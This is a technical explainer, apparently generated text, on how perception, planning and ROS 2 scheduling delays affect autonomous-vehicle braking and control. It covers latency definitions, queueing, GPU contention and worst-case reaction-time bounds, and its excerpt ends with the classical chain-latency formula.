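# How Perception Delay Causes Planning and Control Errors in Autonomous Vehicles

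## The driving pipeline and the delays in it

Many times a second, an autonomous vehicle's cameras, radars and laser scanners record the road, its software works out what is there and where to go, and its steering, motor and brakes carry out the resulting commands. Each step takes time, and traffic keeps moving meanwhile. Perception latency is the time from when a sensor captures the scene to when the detected objects are available to the next piece of software. If the ego vehicle (the autonomous vehicle under study) travels at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, with a perception latency of 100 ms, it moves 2.5 m between the camera taking the picture and the detections arriving.

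Software can correct part of this. The ego vehicle measures its own motion, so it can correctly shift the recorded position of a parked car by 2.5 m. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* that data on the ego vehicle's position can align old and new frames, but the motion of other objects remains difficult to model. Most of the harm from delay therefore occurs when somebody has done something new since the frame was captured, such as braking or stepping off a kerb.

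### What each stage takes in and passes on

Autonomous vehicles usually have a modular design, in which separate programs each do part of the job and pass their results to the next program. *Architecture 1.0*, from the public documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, shows a typical layout. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the task in much the same way.

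The sensing stage collects and cleans the raw data. Cameras produce images, radar measures distances and speeds, and LiDAR, a laser scanner, produces a point cloud, a set of measured points in three dimensions. The sensors run at different rates, typically 30–60 Hz for cameras, 10–20 Hz for LiDAR and 10–30 Hz for radar, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). Software that combines their data has to align readings taken at different times, which adds delay.

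Perception takes in sensor data, a map, and the ego vehicle's position from a separate localization module. According to Autoware's *Perception component design*, perception outputs detected objects, the points that belong to obstacles, the state of traffic lights, and a grid that marks blind spots. Each detection covers one frame, and tracking links detections across frames. It gives each object an ID, estimates its velocity, and keeps a record of it, called a track. Prediction uses the tracks and the map to produce possible future paths for each object, with their probabilities. Autoware treats tracking and prediction as part of perception, but perception latency includes only the time up to the output of detections.

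Planning combines the predicted objects, obstacles and traffic lights with the map, the route and the ego vehicle's motion. It outputs a trajectory, which is a list of positions, speeds and accelerations for the vehicle to follow. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, a trajectory usually covers 10 seconds, with a point every 0.1 seconds. If a new plan is late, the vehicle continues smoothly along the previous trajectory, which still has seconds left to run but was planned for an older scene.

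Control compares the trajectory with the vehicle's current state. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, it computes a target steering angle, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and an adapter converts these into pedal positions or brake pressure. Control runs more often than perception and planning. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* gives 2023 reference rates of 10 Hz for perception and planning, 33 Hz for control and 50 Hz for localization. Each plan therefore serves about three control commands, and every command combines a recent estimate of the ego vehicle's position with much older estimates of other road users' positions.

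An end-to-end system replaces most of this pipeline with a single neural network. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) describes a version in which the network takes in camera images and the vehicle's speed and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes another, in which the network outputs a trajectory for an ordinary controller to follow. Neither version has to produce a list of detections partway through, so there may be no separate perception latency to measure, only the total from sensing to actuation. The delay remains, because the camera still has to capture an image, the network has to process it and the brakes have to respond. Engineers also lose the ability to find the slow stage by timing each handover, as they can in a modular system. Kapse notes that in modular systems an error in one module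 spreads to the modules after it. A stale detection spreads in the same way.

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility that runs an end-to-end path and a modular line side by side. The end-to-end path drives in normal operation, and the modular line monitors whether its output respects the route and the traffic rules. The paper gives practical reasons for keeping the modular line: different suppliers develop different parts, new sensors and features are most naturally added as separate modules, and safety work under ISO 26262 assumes functions that engineers can verify one at a time.

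### One braking event on a clock

The ego vehicle is again travelling at 25 m/s, this time behind a car that starts to brake at time zero. The ego vehicle's camera takes 30 frames a second. The times below are round numbers chosen for illustration, except the final 20 ms, which is based on *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020). In the small low-speed shuttles that paper describes, a command takes about 1 ms to cross the vehicle's internal network, and the mechanical parts take about 19 ms to start reacting.

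| Time (ms) | Event | Distance the ego vehicle has covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The car ahead starts to brake | 0 |
| 20 | The ego vehicle's camera exposes its next frame | 0.5 |
| 40 | The image reaches the computer | 1.0 |
| 100 | The perception network finishes its detections | 2.5 |
| 120 | The detections are available to the tracker | 3.0 |
| 140 | Tracking and prediction finish; the planner is still busy with older data | 3.5 |
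| 160 | The planner starts on the new data | 4.0 |
| 220 | The planner finishes a trajectory that brakes | 5.5 |
| 240 | The controller issues the brake command | 6.0 |
| 260 | The ego vehicle begins to slow down | 6.5 |

Inference time is the time a perception network takes to turn one sensor frame into detections, including preparing the image and cleaning up the raw output. In the table, it runs from 40 to 100 ms, a total of 60 ms. Published figures often cover less. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term for the call to the model alone and notes that such a figure is only a lower bound on the full delay, so it can show that a model is too slow for a vehicle but not that it is fast enough. *All You Need for Object Detection* recommends including preprocessing, sensor synchronization and post-processing in reported latency. Perception latency in the table is 100 ms, from 20 to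 120 ms, because it also includes the time the image takes to travel from the camera to the network and the detections take to reach the tracker.

Actuation lag is the time between a command and the braking or acceleration it asks for, here the last 20 ms.

Reaction time, written ρ in the safe-distance formulas, runs from an event in the world to the first vehicle response that reflects it. In the table it is 260 ms, or 6.5 m of road. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, split it into parts:

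t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble

Here t_sensor is the wait for the next sensor frame, t_module is the time the software modules spend working, and t_bubble is the time a frame sits idle because a module is still occupied. Counting image transfer and message passing as module time, the table gives 20 + 180 + 20 = 220 ms. This is less than 260 ms because Liu and colleagues measure only up to the driving decision, before control and actuation. They also object to the common practice of using the computer's end-to-end latency as the reaction time, because this leaves out the wait for the next frame and assumes that the software registers a change in the first frame that contains it. Trackers commonly require several detections before they start a track, to avoid tracking false detections, so the software can take several extra frames to register a pedestrian who appears suddenly.

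Data age is how old the sensor data behind a command is when the command takes effect. The brake command takes effect at 260 ms and is based on a frame from 20 ms, so its data age is 240 ms. Data age is easy to confuse with reaction time because both describe a cause-effect chain, the sequence of tasks through which a sensor reading influences an actuator command. *End-to-end Analysis and Design of a Drone Flight Controller* (2018) distinguishes them by applying a limit on reaction time to the first output that a reading affects and a limit on freshness to the last. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) uses the worst cases of both, maximum reaction time and maximum data age. The last output matters because a plan stays in force until another replaces it. With ten plans a second, the ego vehicle in the table is acting on sensor data 340 ms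 old just before the next plan takes over.

Jitter is the variation in a delay from one cycle to the next. Its effect on the plan depends on what triggers the planner. For example, inference might take 90 ms instead of 60 when the next frame shows a crowded crossing. If the planner starts whenever it is free, the wait in the table absorbs most of the difference and the plan comes only 10 ms later. If the planner starts on a 100 ms timer, the new data can arrive just after the timer fires, and the plan then comes 100 ms later. ROS 2, the messaging framework Autoware runs on, has both kinds of trigger.

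### Ten results a second, 300 ms behind

Latency is how long one result takes, and throughput is how many results come out per second. A car factory can finish a car every minute even though each car spends a day on the line. Similarly, driving software can produce results at short intervals even though each result takes longer than one interval to compute.

In the Sony Honda computer, each software component on the main path works to a 100 ms cycle and then passes its result on, so several frames are in progress at once at different stages. The planner outputs ten trajectories a second, but Saito and colleagues report an average delay of 296 ms from camera shutter to planner output, within a design budget of 350 ms. Inferring the delay from the output rate alone would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about three. A car moving at 25 m/s travels 7.4 m in 296 ms.

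Let L be the latency and T the interval between results, both constant. A result is already L old when it comes out, and the vehicle uses it until the next one arrives, so the age of the result in use ranges from L to L + T. If an event happens just after an exposure, the next frame captures it T later and processing takes another L, so the worst-case delay in responding is also L + T. For the Sony Honda computer at its average latency, this delay is 396 ms, excluding control and actuation.

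If a system finishes processing each frame before starting the next, the interval between processed frames, T, equals the latency, L, and the frame in use can be up to 2L old. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) derives this doubling for the response time of drones, and Peng and colleagues derive it for the age of detections in cars. With 100 ms of latency at 25 m/s, a car has moved between 2.5 and 5 m since the frame in use was captured.

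Letting the stages overlap, which engineers call pipelining, shortens T but not L. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* warns that pipelining can even lengthen L, because parallel processes have to communicate, and so slow the overall response. *Chanakya* (2021) explains that adding graphics processors likewise lets a perception system work on more frames in parallel, but each frame takes as long as before. Yu and colleagues therefore treat their target of ten commands a second as easier to meet than their latency target.

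A system needs the original capture time to know how old its data are. Saito and colleagues tag each piece of data with the exposure time of the original camera frame and carry the tag through to the planner. An earlier version of their design stamped data with the time it merged the sensor streams, so the data looked newer than they were from that point on.

### Constant delay, varying delay and missing results

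Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that each part of a driving system must produce results that are timely as well as correct. Sensor data must not be too stale, and a command must arrive while it still makes physical sense for a moving vehicle. A correct result that arrives too late, too early, out of order or not at all is a timing fault. The effect of a timing fault depends largely on whether the delay is steady, whether it fluctuates, or whether the result never arrives.

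Constant delay is the easiest kind to handle because software can correct for it. If detections are always 300 ms old, the tracker can move each car forward by the distance it would travel in 0.3 seconds at its last measured speed. The correction fails when the speed changes. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² just after the exposure, the corrected position is ½ × 6 × 0.3² = 0.27 m too far forward, which is tolerable, but the assumed speed is 1.8 m/s too high, and that error affects every prediction that uses the speed. Actuation lag causes the same problem at the end of the pipeline. Autoware's controller can compensate for drivetrain delay, but according to its documentation, compensation does not remove the effect entirely, especially when speed changes suddenly.

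A fixed correction for delay leaves errors when the delay varies. If a system allows for 100 ms when the true figure is 160 ms, a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s misplaces a stationary object by 1.5 m. Accurate timestamps let software compute how old each detection is, but the planner still has to estimate how long the rest of the chain will take. Autoware's drivetrain compensation accepts only fixed values, one for steering and one shared by accelerator and brake. Peng and colleagues point out that random latency also spaces the processed frames unevenly, which degrades the output of networks trained to combine several past frames at a regular rate.

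When processing takes longer than the interval between frames, some frames produce no results. Taranco and González (2026), in *MVP*, describe the standard remedy, a queue that holds only the newest waiting frame and discards the older one, which is called a frame drop. If a camera captures 30 frames a second and the processor needs 60 ms per frame, the processor can finish fewer than 17 frames a second, so the queue drops about 13. Each processed frame waits no more than 33 ms in the queue, and its total delay after reaching the queue stays below about 93 ms. Latency figures don't reflect the drops because they include only processed frames. Taranco and González therefore separately measure how long new content in the scene takes to appear in any output. If a cyclist first comes into view in a dropped frame, the system can't detect the cyclist until the processor finishes a later frame.

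## Why perception takes time and why the time varies

Perception usually takes a driving computer longer than localization, planning and control combined. For *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues collected over 200 hours of data from test vehicles of the self-driving company Pony.ai. Each vehicle had an Intel Xeon processor and an NVIDIA Titan V graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Perception accounted for 74% of the computing delay, and LiDAR perception alone for 65%. Several times, a vehicle had to brake hard because LiDAR perception was late.

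The LiDAR delivered a scan every 100 ms, and perception sometimes took longer than that to process one. These overruns came either a few at a time or in runs of more than 100 scans, which last over ten seconds and would not show up in an average latency.

### From exposure to fused objects

Some delay arises during capture. A LiDAR that turns 20 times a second takes 50 ms to complete a sweep, so the first points in a scan are 50 ms older than the last.

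Pre-processing then converts the raw data into the network's input format. For a camera image, this means resizing it, converting its colours and copying it into the GPU's memory. For a point cloud, it usually means sorting the points into grid cells.

The network multiplies and adds numbers in a long series of layers. *M100* (2026), a description of a driving chip by the carmaker Li Auto, lists the number of operations in each part of UniAD, a network that covers everything from detection to planning. One pass through all the parts takes about 5,300 billion operations. Extracting visual features from the camera images takes 45% of them, and merging the camera views into a single view from above takes another 28%. In many networks the number of operations is the same for every image, so an image of an empty road takes as many as an image of a crowded junction.

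The raw output contains many overlapping boxes for the same object. Software commonly removes the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. In the worst case, none of the K candidates overlap enough for deletion, and the software has to compare every pair, which takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates and 499,500 for 1,000, so ten times as many candidates require about a hundred times as many comparisons. When many boxes cover the same car, the first few rounds delete most of them and the total is much lower. A crowd of separate objects is closer to the worst case because more boxes survive each round.

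Fusion combines the detections from different sensors. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the fusion step waits for a LiDAR result before it adds data from cameras and radar, so a slow LiDAR detector also delays the other sensors' detections (Pham, Costa and colleagues, *ADPerf*, 2025).

### Crowded scenes, rain and network design

*Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) was an early attempt to find out which of these steps causes the variation. The tests ran mainly on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded NVIDIA board with the same chip as one of the company's car computers. For four of the seven perception networks tested, the slowest frame took over 100 ms longer than the fastest. LaneNet, a lane detector, averaged 82 ms and finished within 160 ms more than 95% of the time, but its slowest frame took about 340 ms. If an engineer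 reserves enough time for that slowest frame, the processor is idle for most of the reserved time on more than 95% of frames.

The cause of the variation depended on the network's design. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one, so it does more work when a scene contains more objects. Its post-processing time had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of detected objects and explained most of the variation in its total time. A one-stage detector such as YOLOv3 evaluates a fixed set of boxes in a single pass. For YOLOv3, the correlation with the number of objects was only 0.43, and it took about as long to process city streets as country roads.

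When Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to the images, the average latency of the lane detector PINet fell from 229 ms in dry weather to 190 ms at 200 mm of rain an hour. The rain hid lanes and objects, so the network proposed fewer candidates. A drop in latency can therefore mean that the network is missing lanes or objects.

Crowded scenes also slow LiDAR perception by producing more points to process. Zhao and colleagues found that nearby, densely packed obstacles slowed perception most, because they reflect more laser pulses.

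The rule has exceptions. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) timed three networks that label the space around the car as free or occupied. One of them, SparseOcc, adjusts its amount of computation to the input. The standard deviation of its latency was 27.5% of the mean, yet its latency had practically no correlation with the number of objects in the scene. For OPUS, which always processes the same number of queries, the standard deviation was only 1.1% of the mean.

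### Measurements on Apollo and Autoware

Pham and colleagues timed complete detection modules in Apollo and Autoware by recording when each message entered a component and when the result came out. They ran both on a desktop computer with a 16-core AMD Ryzen processor, 256 GiB of memory and an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, so the results don't show how fast either system runs on a car's own computer. Apollo processed recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset with LiDAR at 20 Hz and cameras at 12 Hz, and Autoware processed random traffic from the simulator AWSIM.

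In Apollo, detecting objects in camera images took 8 ms on average, fusion took 4 ms, and 3D detection in LiDAR data took 116 ms. Autoware used only LiDAR detection, which averaged 128 ms. In both systems, latency rose with the number of detections. Apollo detected more than 50 obstacles in fewer than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 scans, so the measurements provide little evidence about the densest traffic.

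Pham and colleagues found that Apollo dropped 52.7% of the LiDAR scans. Its detector also keeps only the newest waiting scan. Suppose scans arrive every 50 ms, starting at time zero, and each takes 116 ms to process. The detector finishes the first scan at 116 ms, then takes the one that arrived at 100 ms and discards the one from 50 ms. Over time, it processes 8.6 of the 20 scans that arrive each second and drops 57%, slightly more than the measured share. Each processed scan waits up to 50 ms before processing starts, so its result comes out 116 to 166 ms after the scan arrives.

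The high drop rate is partly due to the dataset. Apollo's default LiDAR rate is 10 Hz, half that of nuScenes, and at 10 Hz the same detector would drop about 14% of scans. Autoware dropped 6.8%, although a detector that needs 128 ms and handles one scan at a time would drop about 22% at 10 Hz. Autoware may have worked on parts of two scans at once, or the simulator may have delivered scans more slowly. Pham and colleagues note that Autoware has no general rule for late data. Its point-cloud pre-processor uses a timer that engineers have to tune to the sensor's rate.

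To see how easily latency rises, the same team altered nuScenes scans and ran them through PointPillars, the type of network Apollo uses, and CenterPoint, the type Autoware uses. Stray points just outside each object created extra candidate boxes and raised average latency by up to 6.2 ms for PointPillars and 3.9 ms for CenterPoint. Extra copies of vehicles added 11.5 ms for CenterPoint, raising its share of dropped scans to about 16%, but made almost no difference to PointPillars. PointPillars also produced 84 fewer raw detections per scan than CenterPoint on average, even though its median latency was 41 ms longer. So the number of candidates helps explain why a network's latency varies between scans, but not the difference in latency between the two networks. The dropped scans also affected trajectory prediction and, in one simulated test, Autoware's driving.

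### A queue that grows for hours

Pham and colleagues also built a queueing model, which treats each component as a service counter. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of frames that reach the component each second, and the service rate, μ, is the number it can process each second. If λ is greater than μ, the component can't keep up, even if the frames arrive at regular intervals. The table gives the model's results for 3D detection.

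| Setup | Arriving per second (λ) | Capacity per second (μ) | Processed per second | Average number in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, nuScenes rate | 20 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 574,828 |
| Apollo, default rate | 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 74,995 |
| Apollo, fewer than five detections | 10 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 20 |
| Autoware, default rate | 10 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 1,096,202 |

At 20 scans a second, the queue of 574,828 scans in the first row holds eight hours of LiDAR data. Real cars don't build up such a queue because their systems keep only the newest scan. Pham and colleagues set the same limit in the simulator but report that it did not work, so the simulated queue kept growing. Its length mostly reflects how long the simulation ran. A queue that grows by 11.5 scans a second for 100,000 seconds has an average length of 575,000 scans, which almost exactly matches the first row. Autoware's queue is longer even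 though its detector falls behind more slowly, which fits a run about ten times as long.

A real system would drop the surplus frames, at about the rates worked out above. Apollo's camera detector would keep up easily, but some of its results would have no LiDAR result to combine with and would be wasted.

In the third setup, detection is fast enough, but the average queue in the model is still 20 scans. The queue is this long because the times between scan arrivals and the processing times are assumed to follow exponential distributions. The average number of scans in such a queue is U/(1 − U), where U = λ/μ, which is 0.952 here. Real LiDAR scans arrive at regular intervals, and between 71% and 79% of Apollo's latencies were within 20 ms of the median, so the real queue would be much shorter. With so little spare capacity, though, a few slow scans in a row would still cause drops.

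### Sharing the GPU

A driving computer runs several networks at once, and sometimes the passengers' screens. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, YOLOv3's latency had a standard deviation of 2% of its mean when it ran alone and about 15% when a second network was running. When they ran object detection, image segmentation and localization together, the longest delays for detection and segmentation approached 4 seconds, including the time to pass images between programs.

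Networks can slow each other down even when each has its own section of the GPU. *PairSight* (2026) traces this interference to the cache and memory path that all sections share. The slowdown depends on which operations run at the same time, and it can be greater for one network than for the other. Engineers therefore can't work out the combined latency from the time each network takes alone.

The main processor (CPU) can also cause delays because it usually has to start each piece of work on the GPU, which sits idle if the CPU is busy. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) compares this arrangement with one in which the GPU runs the whole processing loop itself. With no other load, typical times were similar, but only the CPU-driven version had occasional very long delays.

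*VUDA* (2026) shows how graphics can compete with perception for GPU time on a Jetson AGX Orin, the successor to the Xavier board. A small segmentation network shared the GPU with a program that drew images as fast as it could. The network had to finish within 33 ms to keep up with a 30 Hz camera, but its median latency was about 69 ms. Dividing the GPU better reduced the median to 57 ms, which was still too slow.

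Latency varies even when the input never changes. Que and colleagues fed the same data to a standard image network 100,000 times on several computers and compared the slowest run with the median. On a Jetson Orin NX, the slowest run took between 1.1 and 4.4 times the median, depending on the power setting and the trial. On an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, the ratio was 1.07 when the GPU was otherwise idle and 2.13 when another program was using it. The highest ratio was 23.6, on a data-centre card in a shared cluster. Because the input was identical each time, the variation must have come from the hardware, the operating system or other programs.

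Benchmarks have started to account for slow frames. In *MLPerf Automotive*, Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) rank driving computers by their 99.9th percentile time, within which 999 of every 1,000 frames finish. They chose it over a stricter percentile because that would need much longer test runs. At ten frames a second, a slower frame still occurs about every 100 seconds. Que and colleagues object that no percentile is a guarantee, and the worst case on the Orin kept rising the longer they measured.

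Their alternative is a programmable chip on which part of the calculation always takes the same number of clock cycles. A watchdog program limits the delay from the rest. If a frame isn't ready after 100 ms, the watchdog sends out the previous result, shifted to allow for the car's own motion and marked as stale. In 300,000 trials with a substitute workload, an output always appeared within about 110 ms. However, the reused result omits any pedestrian who first appeared in the late frame. The full perception network is also far too slow on this chip, at about 1.3 seconds a frame.

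Dropping late work is another way to keep delays short. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) considers a chip that runs both driving and passenger-cabin tasks. With an ordinary scheduler, discarding tasks that missed their deadlines greatly reduced the latency of the others. As with dropped camera frames, the lower latency figure excludes the tasks that never finished.

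### Paying for accuracy with time

Engineers can shorten inference by giving the network lower-resolution images. A 3,840 × 2,160 image has four times as many pixels as a 1,920 × 1,080 one, and a convolutional network, the traditional type for images, needs about four times as much computation to process it. The extra pixels matter most for distant objects. With a lens that covers 60 degrees, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 m away is about 17 pixels across in an image 3,840 pixels wide, but only about 4 in one 960 pixels wide. Some experimental systems switch between resolutions while driving.

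Shojaei and colleagues used the larger size in two of their tests because cars need it for accuracy. On a V100, an older data-centre GPU, the 99.9th-percentile latency was 592 ms for the object detector SSD and 1,728 ms for the segmentation network DeepLabv3+. On the newer H100, these latencies fell to roughly 105 ms and 150 ms. Both networks are small and old by current standards, and the H100 is a server chip that uses far more power than a car can usually supply to its computer.

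Software may reduce the resolution of a camera image before the network receives it. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the same image up to five times in each direction, Faster R-CNN took about as long as before because the software first scaled down oversized images. Latency clearly rose only at ten times the size, and the extra time was in pre-processing.

Another method is quantization, which stores the network's numbers with fewer bits, often 8 instead of 32. This reduces memory traffic and speeds up the arithmetic, but makes the numbers less precise. Earlier results for UniAD and the 3D detector BEVFormer showed that versions that mixed 8-bit and 16-bit numbers kept between 99% and 99.9% of the original accuracy, so Shojaei and colleagues set 99% as the minimum for those two. The loss was larger for the 8-bit network on Que and colleagues' chip, which reached 92.8% of the full-precision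 score.

Extra checking also takes time. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that scores 90.7 out of 100 on the driving benchmark NAVSIM and takes 102 ms per decision. Adding a step that compares several candidate trajectories and picks the best raises the score to 94.2 and the time to 198 ms. At 25 m/s, a car travels another 2.4 m in the extra time. NAVSIM uses recorded scenes that don't advance while the planner computes, so the higher score doesn't account for the added delay.

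### Large driving models on car computers

The newest end-to-end systems are much slower than the detectors in Apollo and Autoware. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short piece of reasoning and outputs a trajectory. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) timed one such model, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5, on an RTX PRO 6000. One decision took 717 ms: 87 ms to encode the images, 165 ms to load them into the language model with the text prompt, 272 ms to write the reasoning and 193 ms to calculate the trajectory.

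Li and colleagues reduced the total to 151 ms, mostly by removing repeated work. The model had already processed three quarters of the images in each input one step earlier, so they reused those results. A small network drafted the reasoning text for the large one to check, and the model skipped half of the steps that refine the trajectory. The best of six predicted trajectories had an average error of 0.84 m, up from 0.77 m. In 100 simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of driving in the wrong lane rose from 0.45 to 0.51, but each change amounts to only a few drives.

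Embedded computers are several times slower than the workstation card. Li and colleagues also tested the Jetson Thor, a recent embedded board from NVIDIA. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports how long two models took to run on a Jetson AGX Orin mounted in a vehicle. Both models plan with networks trained to predict video.

| Model | Computer | Original time (ms) | After acceleration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
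| Alpamayo 1.5, one trajectory | Jetson Thor | 3,770 | 944 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, six trajectories | Jetson Thor | 14,597 | 1,523 |
| SimWAM | Jetson AGX Orin | 1,710 | 870 |
| DriveWAM | Jetson AGX Orin | 5,105 | 3,733 |

At 25 m/s, a car travels 94 m in the 3.77 seconds that the original Alpamayo takes on the Thor, and 24 m in the time the accelerated version takes.

In these models, the length of the generated text is a new source of variation in decision time. *FactorDrive* (2026) reports an average of 3.46 seconds per decision on an H100 for a model that adapts its reasoning to the scene, and attributes part of the variation to how much text the model generates. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists another model, AutoVLA, at 1.07 seconds in its fast mode and 10.5 seconds in its slow mode. If a model generates more text for difficult scenes, it will take longer to decide in those scenes.

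Published times are hard to compare across machines. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that its own model takes about 540 ms on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and that a rival, ORION, takes about 1,106 ms. Encoding images accounts for about 400 ms of MindDrive's time. On an RTX 4090, a consumer card, *Commit2Drive* (2026) measured 246 ms for MindDrive and 251 ms for ORION, so MindDrive's twofold advantage almost disappeared. The chip also matters for older designs. *M100* reports that the perception part of a modified UniAD ran at 7.9 frames a second on NVIDIA's Thor-U car chip and at 30 on Li Auto's own chip at the same power, though Li Auto has an interest in the result.

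Another approach is to take the slow network out of the path between camera and steering. In Wang and colleagues' system, a large network on one GPU updates its forecast of the scene once a second, while a smaller one on a second GPU combines the latest forecast with current images and plans a trajectory in about 110 ms. The images behind the forecast are between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds old by the time the planner uses it, so no single data age describes a decision that also relies on current images.

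## How ROS 2 adds waiting time between perception and control

In Autoware, the detections from a perception network pass through several more programs before the vehicle can brake. ROS 2 carries the messages between these programs and controls when each one runs. A message can spend more time waiting between programs than being processed by them.

### Nodes, topics, callbacks and executors

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a layer of software between an application and the computer's actual operating system, usually Linux. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an application as a set of nodes, each with its own job, such as tracking objects. Nodes exchange messages over named channels called topics. A detector publishes its list of objects on a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives a copy.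 The detector's code doesn't depend on which nodes subscribe, so developers can replace the detector without changing the tracker.

Developers divide a node's code into callbacks, which are functions that run when triggered. A subscription callback runs when a message arrives on its topic, and a timer callback runs at a fixed interval. Yano and Azumi (2025) explain in *Work-in-Progress* that Autoware uses timers where the next program needs input at a steady rate. For example, its localization module publishes a position every 20 ms, although the scan matching it relies on produces a result only about every 100 ms, so a filter fills in the positions between.

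An executor selects which ready callback runs next. It runs inside an ordinary operating-system thread, so Linux separately controls when it gets processor time.

ROS 2 processes usually exchange messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communication standard. Several suppliers implement DDS, each with different threads and settings, so a delay measured with one version, such as Fast DDS, may not hold for another.

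### A detection message on its way to the brakes

After the detector finishes a list of objects, the first delay is serialization, which converts data in memory into a string of bytes that another process can read. The detector's node copies the list into a ROS 2 message, DDS serializes the message, and the receiving side reverses both steps. A list of objects is short, but images and point clouds go through the same steps earlier in the pipeline and can be several megabytes each.

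If the node sends the message synchronously, the callback that publishes it can't continue until sending finishes. If the node sends it asynchronously, the callback hands the message to a separate DDS thread and continues, but the message may have to wait behind others in that thread.

On the receiving side, another DDS thread puts the message into the tracker's queue for that topic. The default executor works in rounds and takes at most one message per callback in each round, oldest first. If three older messages are waiting and a round takes 50 ms, the new one waits at least 150 ms. A queue with room for only one message avoids this, because each new message overwrites the old one. But Casini and colleagues note that overwriting can lengthen the total delay in some systems.

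The message also has to wait for the current round to end. At the start of a round, known as the polling point, the executor lists the callbacks that are ready. It runs timers first and then subscriptions, letting each callback finish before it starts the next, and checks for newly ready callbacks only when the list is empty. Suppose a round starts with a 5 ms control callback on a timer, a 60 ms point-cloud filter and a 40 ms map update. If a detection message arrives 1 ms into the round, the executor doesn't add its callback to the list until 105 ms. It then runs the control callback again before processing the message, which has waited 109 ms in total. Teper, Bell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* that even the most urgent callback can wait for a whole round like this.

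Long rounds also make timers skip runs. If the control timer in this example has a period of 30 ms, it comes due at 30, 60 and 90 ms, but the executor runs its callback only once for all three, at 105 ms. These rules apply to ROS 2 releases from 2020 to 2024, and developers have since begun to change the order in which callbacks run.

Detections may wait for a timer after they reach the tracker. In the Autoware configuration in Yano and Azumi's 2026 survey, tracking runs on a 100 ms timer, so detections that arrive just after it fires wait almost 100 ms.

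A program that combines data from two sensors may also have to wait for the slower one. ROS 2 can match messages with identical timestamps or, with its ApproximateTime setting, messages whose timestamps are close. If camera detections are ready 60 ms after capture and LiDAR detections from the same moment are ready after 120 ms, the camera detections wait 60 ms. Not every program waits this way. In *Modeling and Scheduling of Fusion Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sobhani and Kim (2025) found that the Autoware node that merges tracked objects waits for all its inputs, while the node that estimates whether a traffic light is hidden runs whenever any input arrives. Other nodes run on a timer and use whatever data has arrived by then.

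The tracker's output reaches the planner through the same kinds of handover, and the planner's trajectory reaches the controller the same way. The controller runs on its own 30 ms timer.

### The longest possible delay

*End-To-End Latency of Cause-Effect Chains* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2024) defines two quantities that engineers use to describe the worst case for a cause-effect chain. Maximum reaction time is the longest possible time from an event in the world to the first output that reflects it. Maximum data age is the longest possible time from a sensor reading to an effect that is still based on it.

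Maximum reaction time and maximum data age are equal if data age includes the whole time a command stays in force. Suppose a camera takes a picture at time zero, and the command based on it stays in force until 400 ms, when a command based on a newer picture replaces it. The data age is 400 ms just before the replacement. If a pedestrian steps into the road just after time zero, the command at 400 ms is the first that can reflect this, so the reaction time is also 400 ms. *On the Equivalence of Maximum Reaction Time and Maximum Data Age* (Günzel, Teper and colleagues, 2023) proves that the two maxima are equal once data have passed through the whole chain for the first time. The proof covers almost any scheduler, and systems that skip some readings or use others twice. Some earlier definitions stop counting data age when the command is issued, which gives a smaller figure.

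For a chain in which every task runs on its own timer, the classical upper bound on reaction time is:

L = (T₁ + R₁) + (T₂ + R₂) + … + (Tₙ + Rₙ)

Here T is a task's period and R is its worst-case response time, the longest time from when the task becomes ready to run until it finishes. Researchers usually credit the bound to *Period Optimization for Hard Real-time Distributed Automotive Systems*, by Davare, Zhu and colleagues (2007). *Synthesis of Task and Message Activation Models in Real-Time Distributed Automotive Systems*, by Zheng, Di Natale and colleagues, came out two months earlier and already contains the formula and its derivation. The two papers share three authors.

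The derivation starts from a task that reads its newest input each time it runs. In the worst case, new data arrive just after the task has read its input, so they wait a full period, T, for the next run, which takes up to R to finish. Because nothing coordinates the timers, this worst case can occur at every task in the chain.

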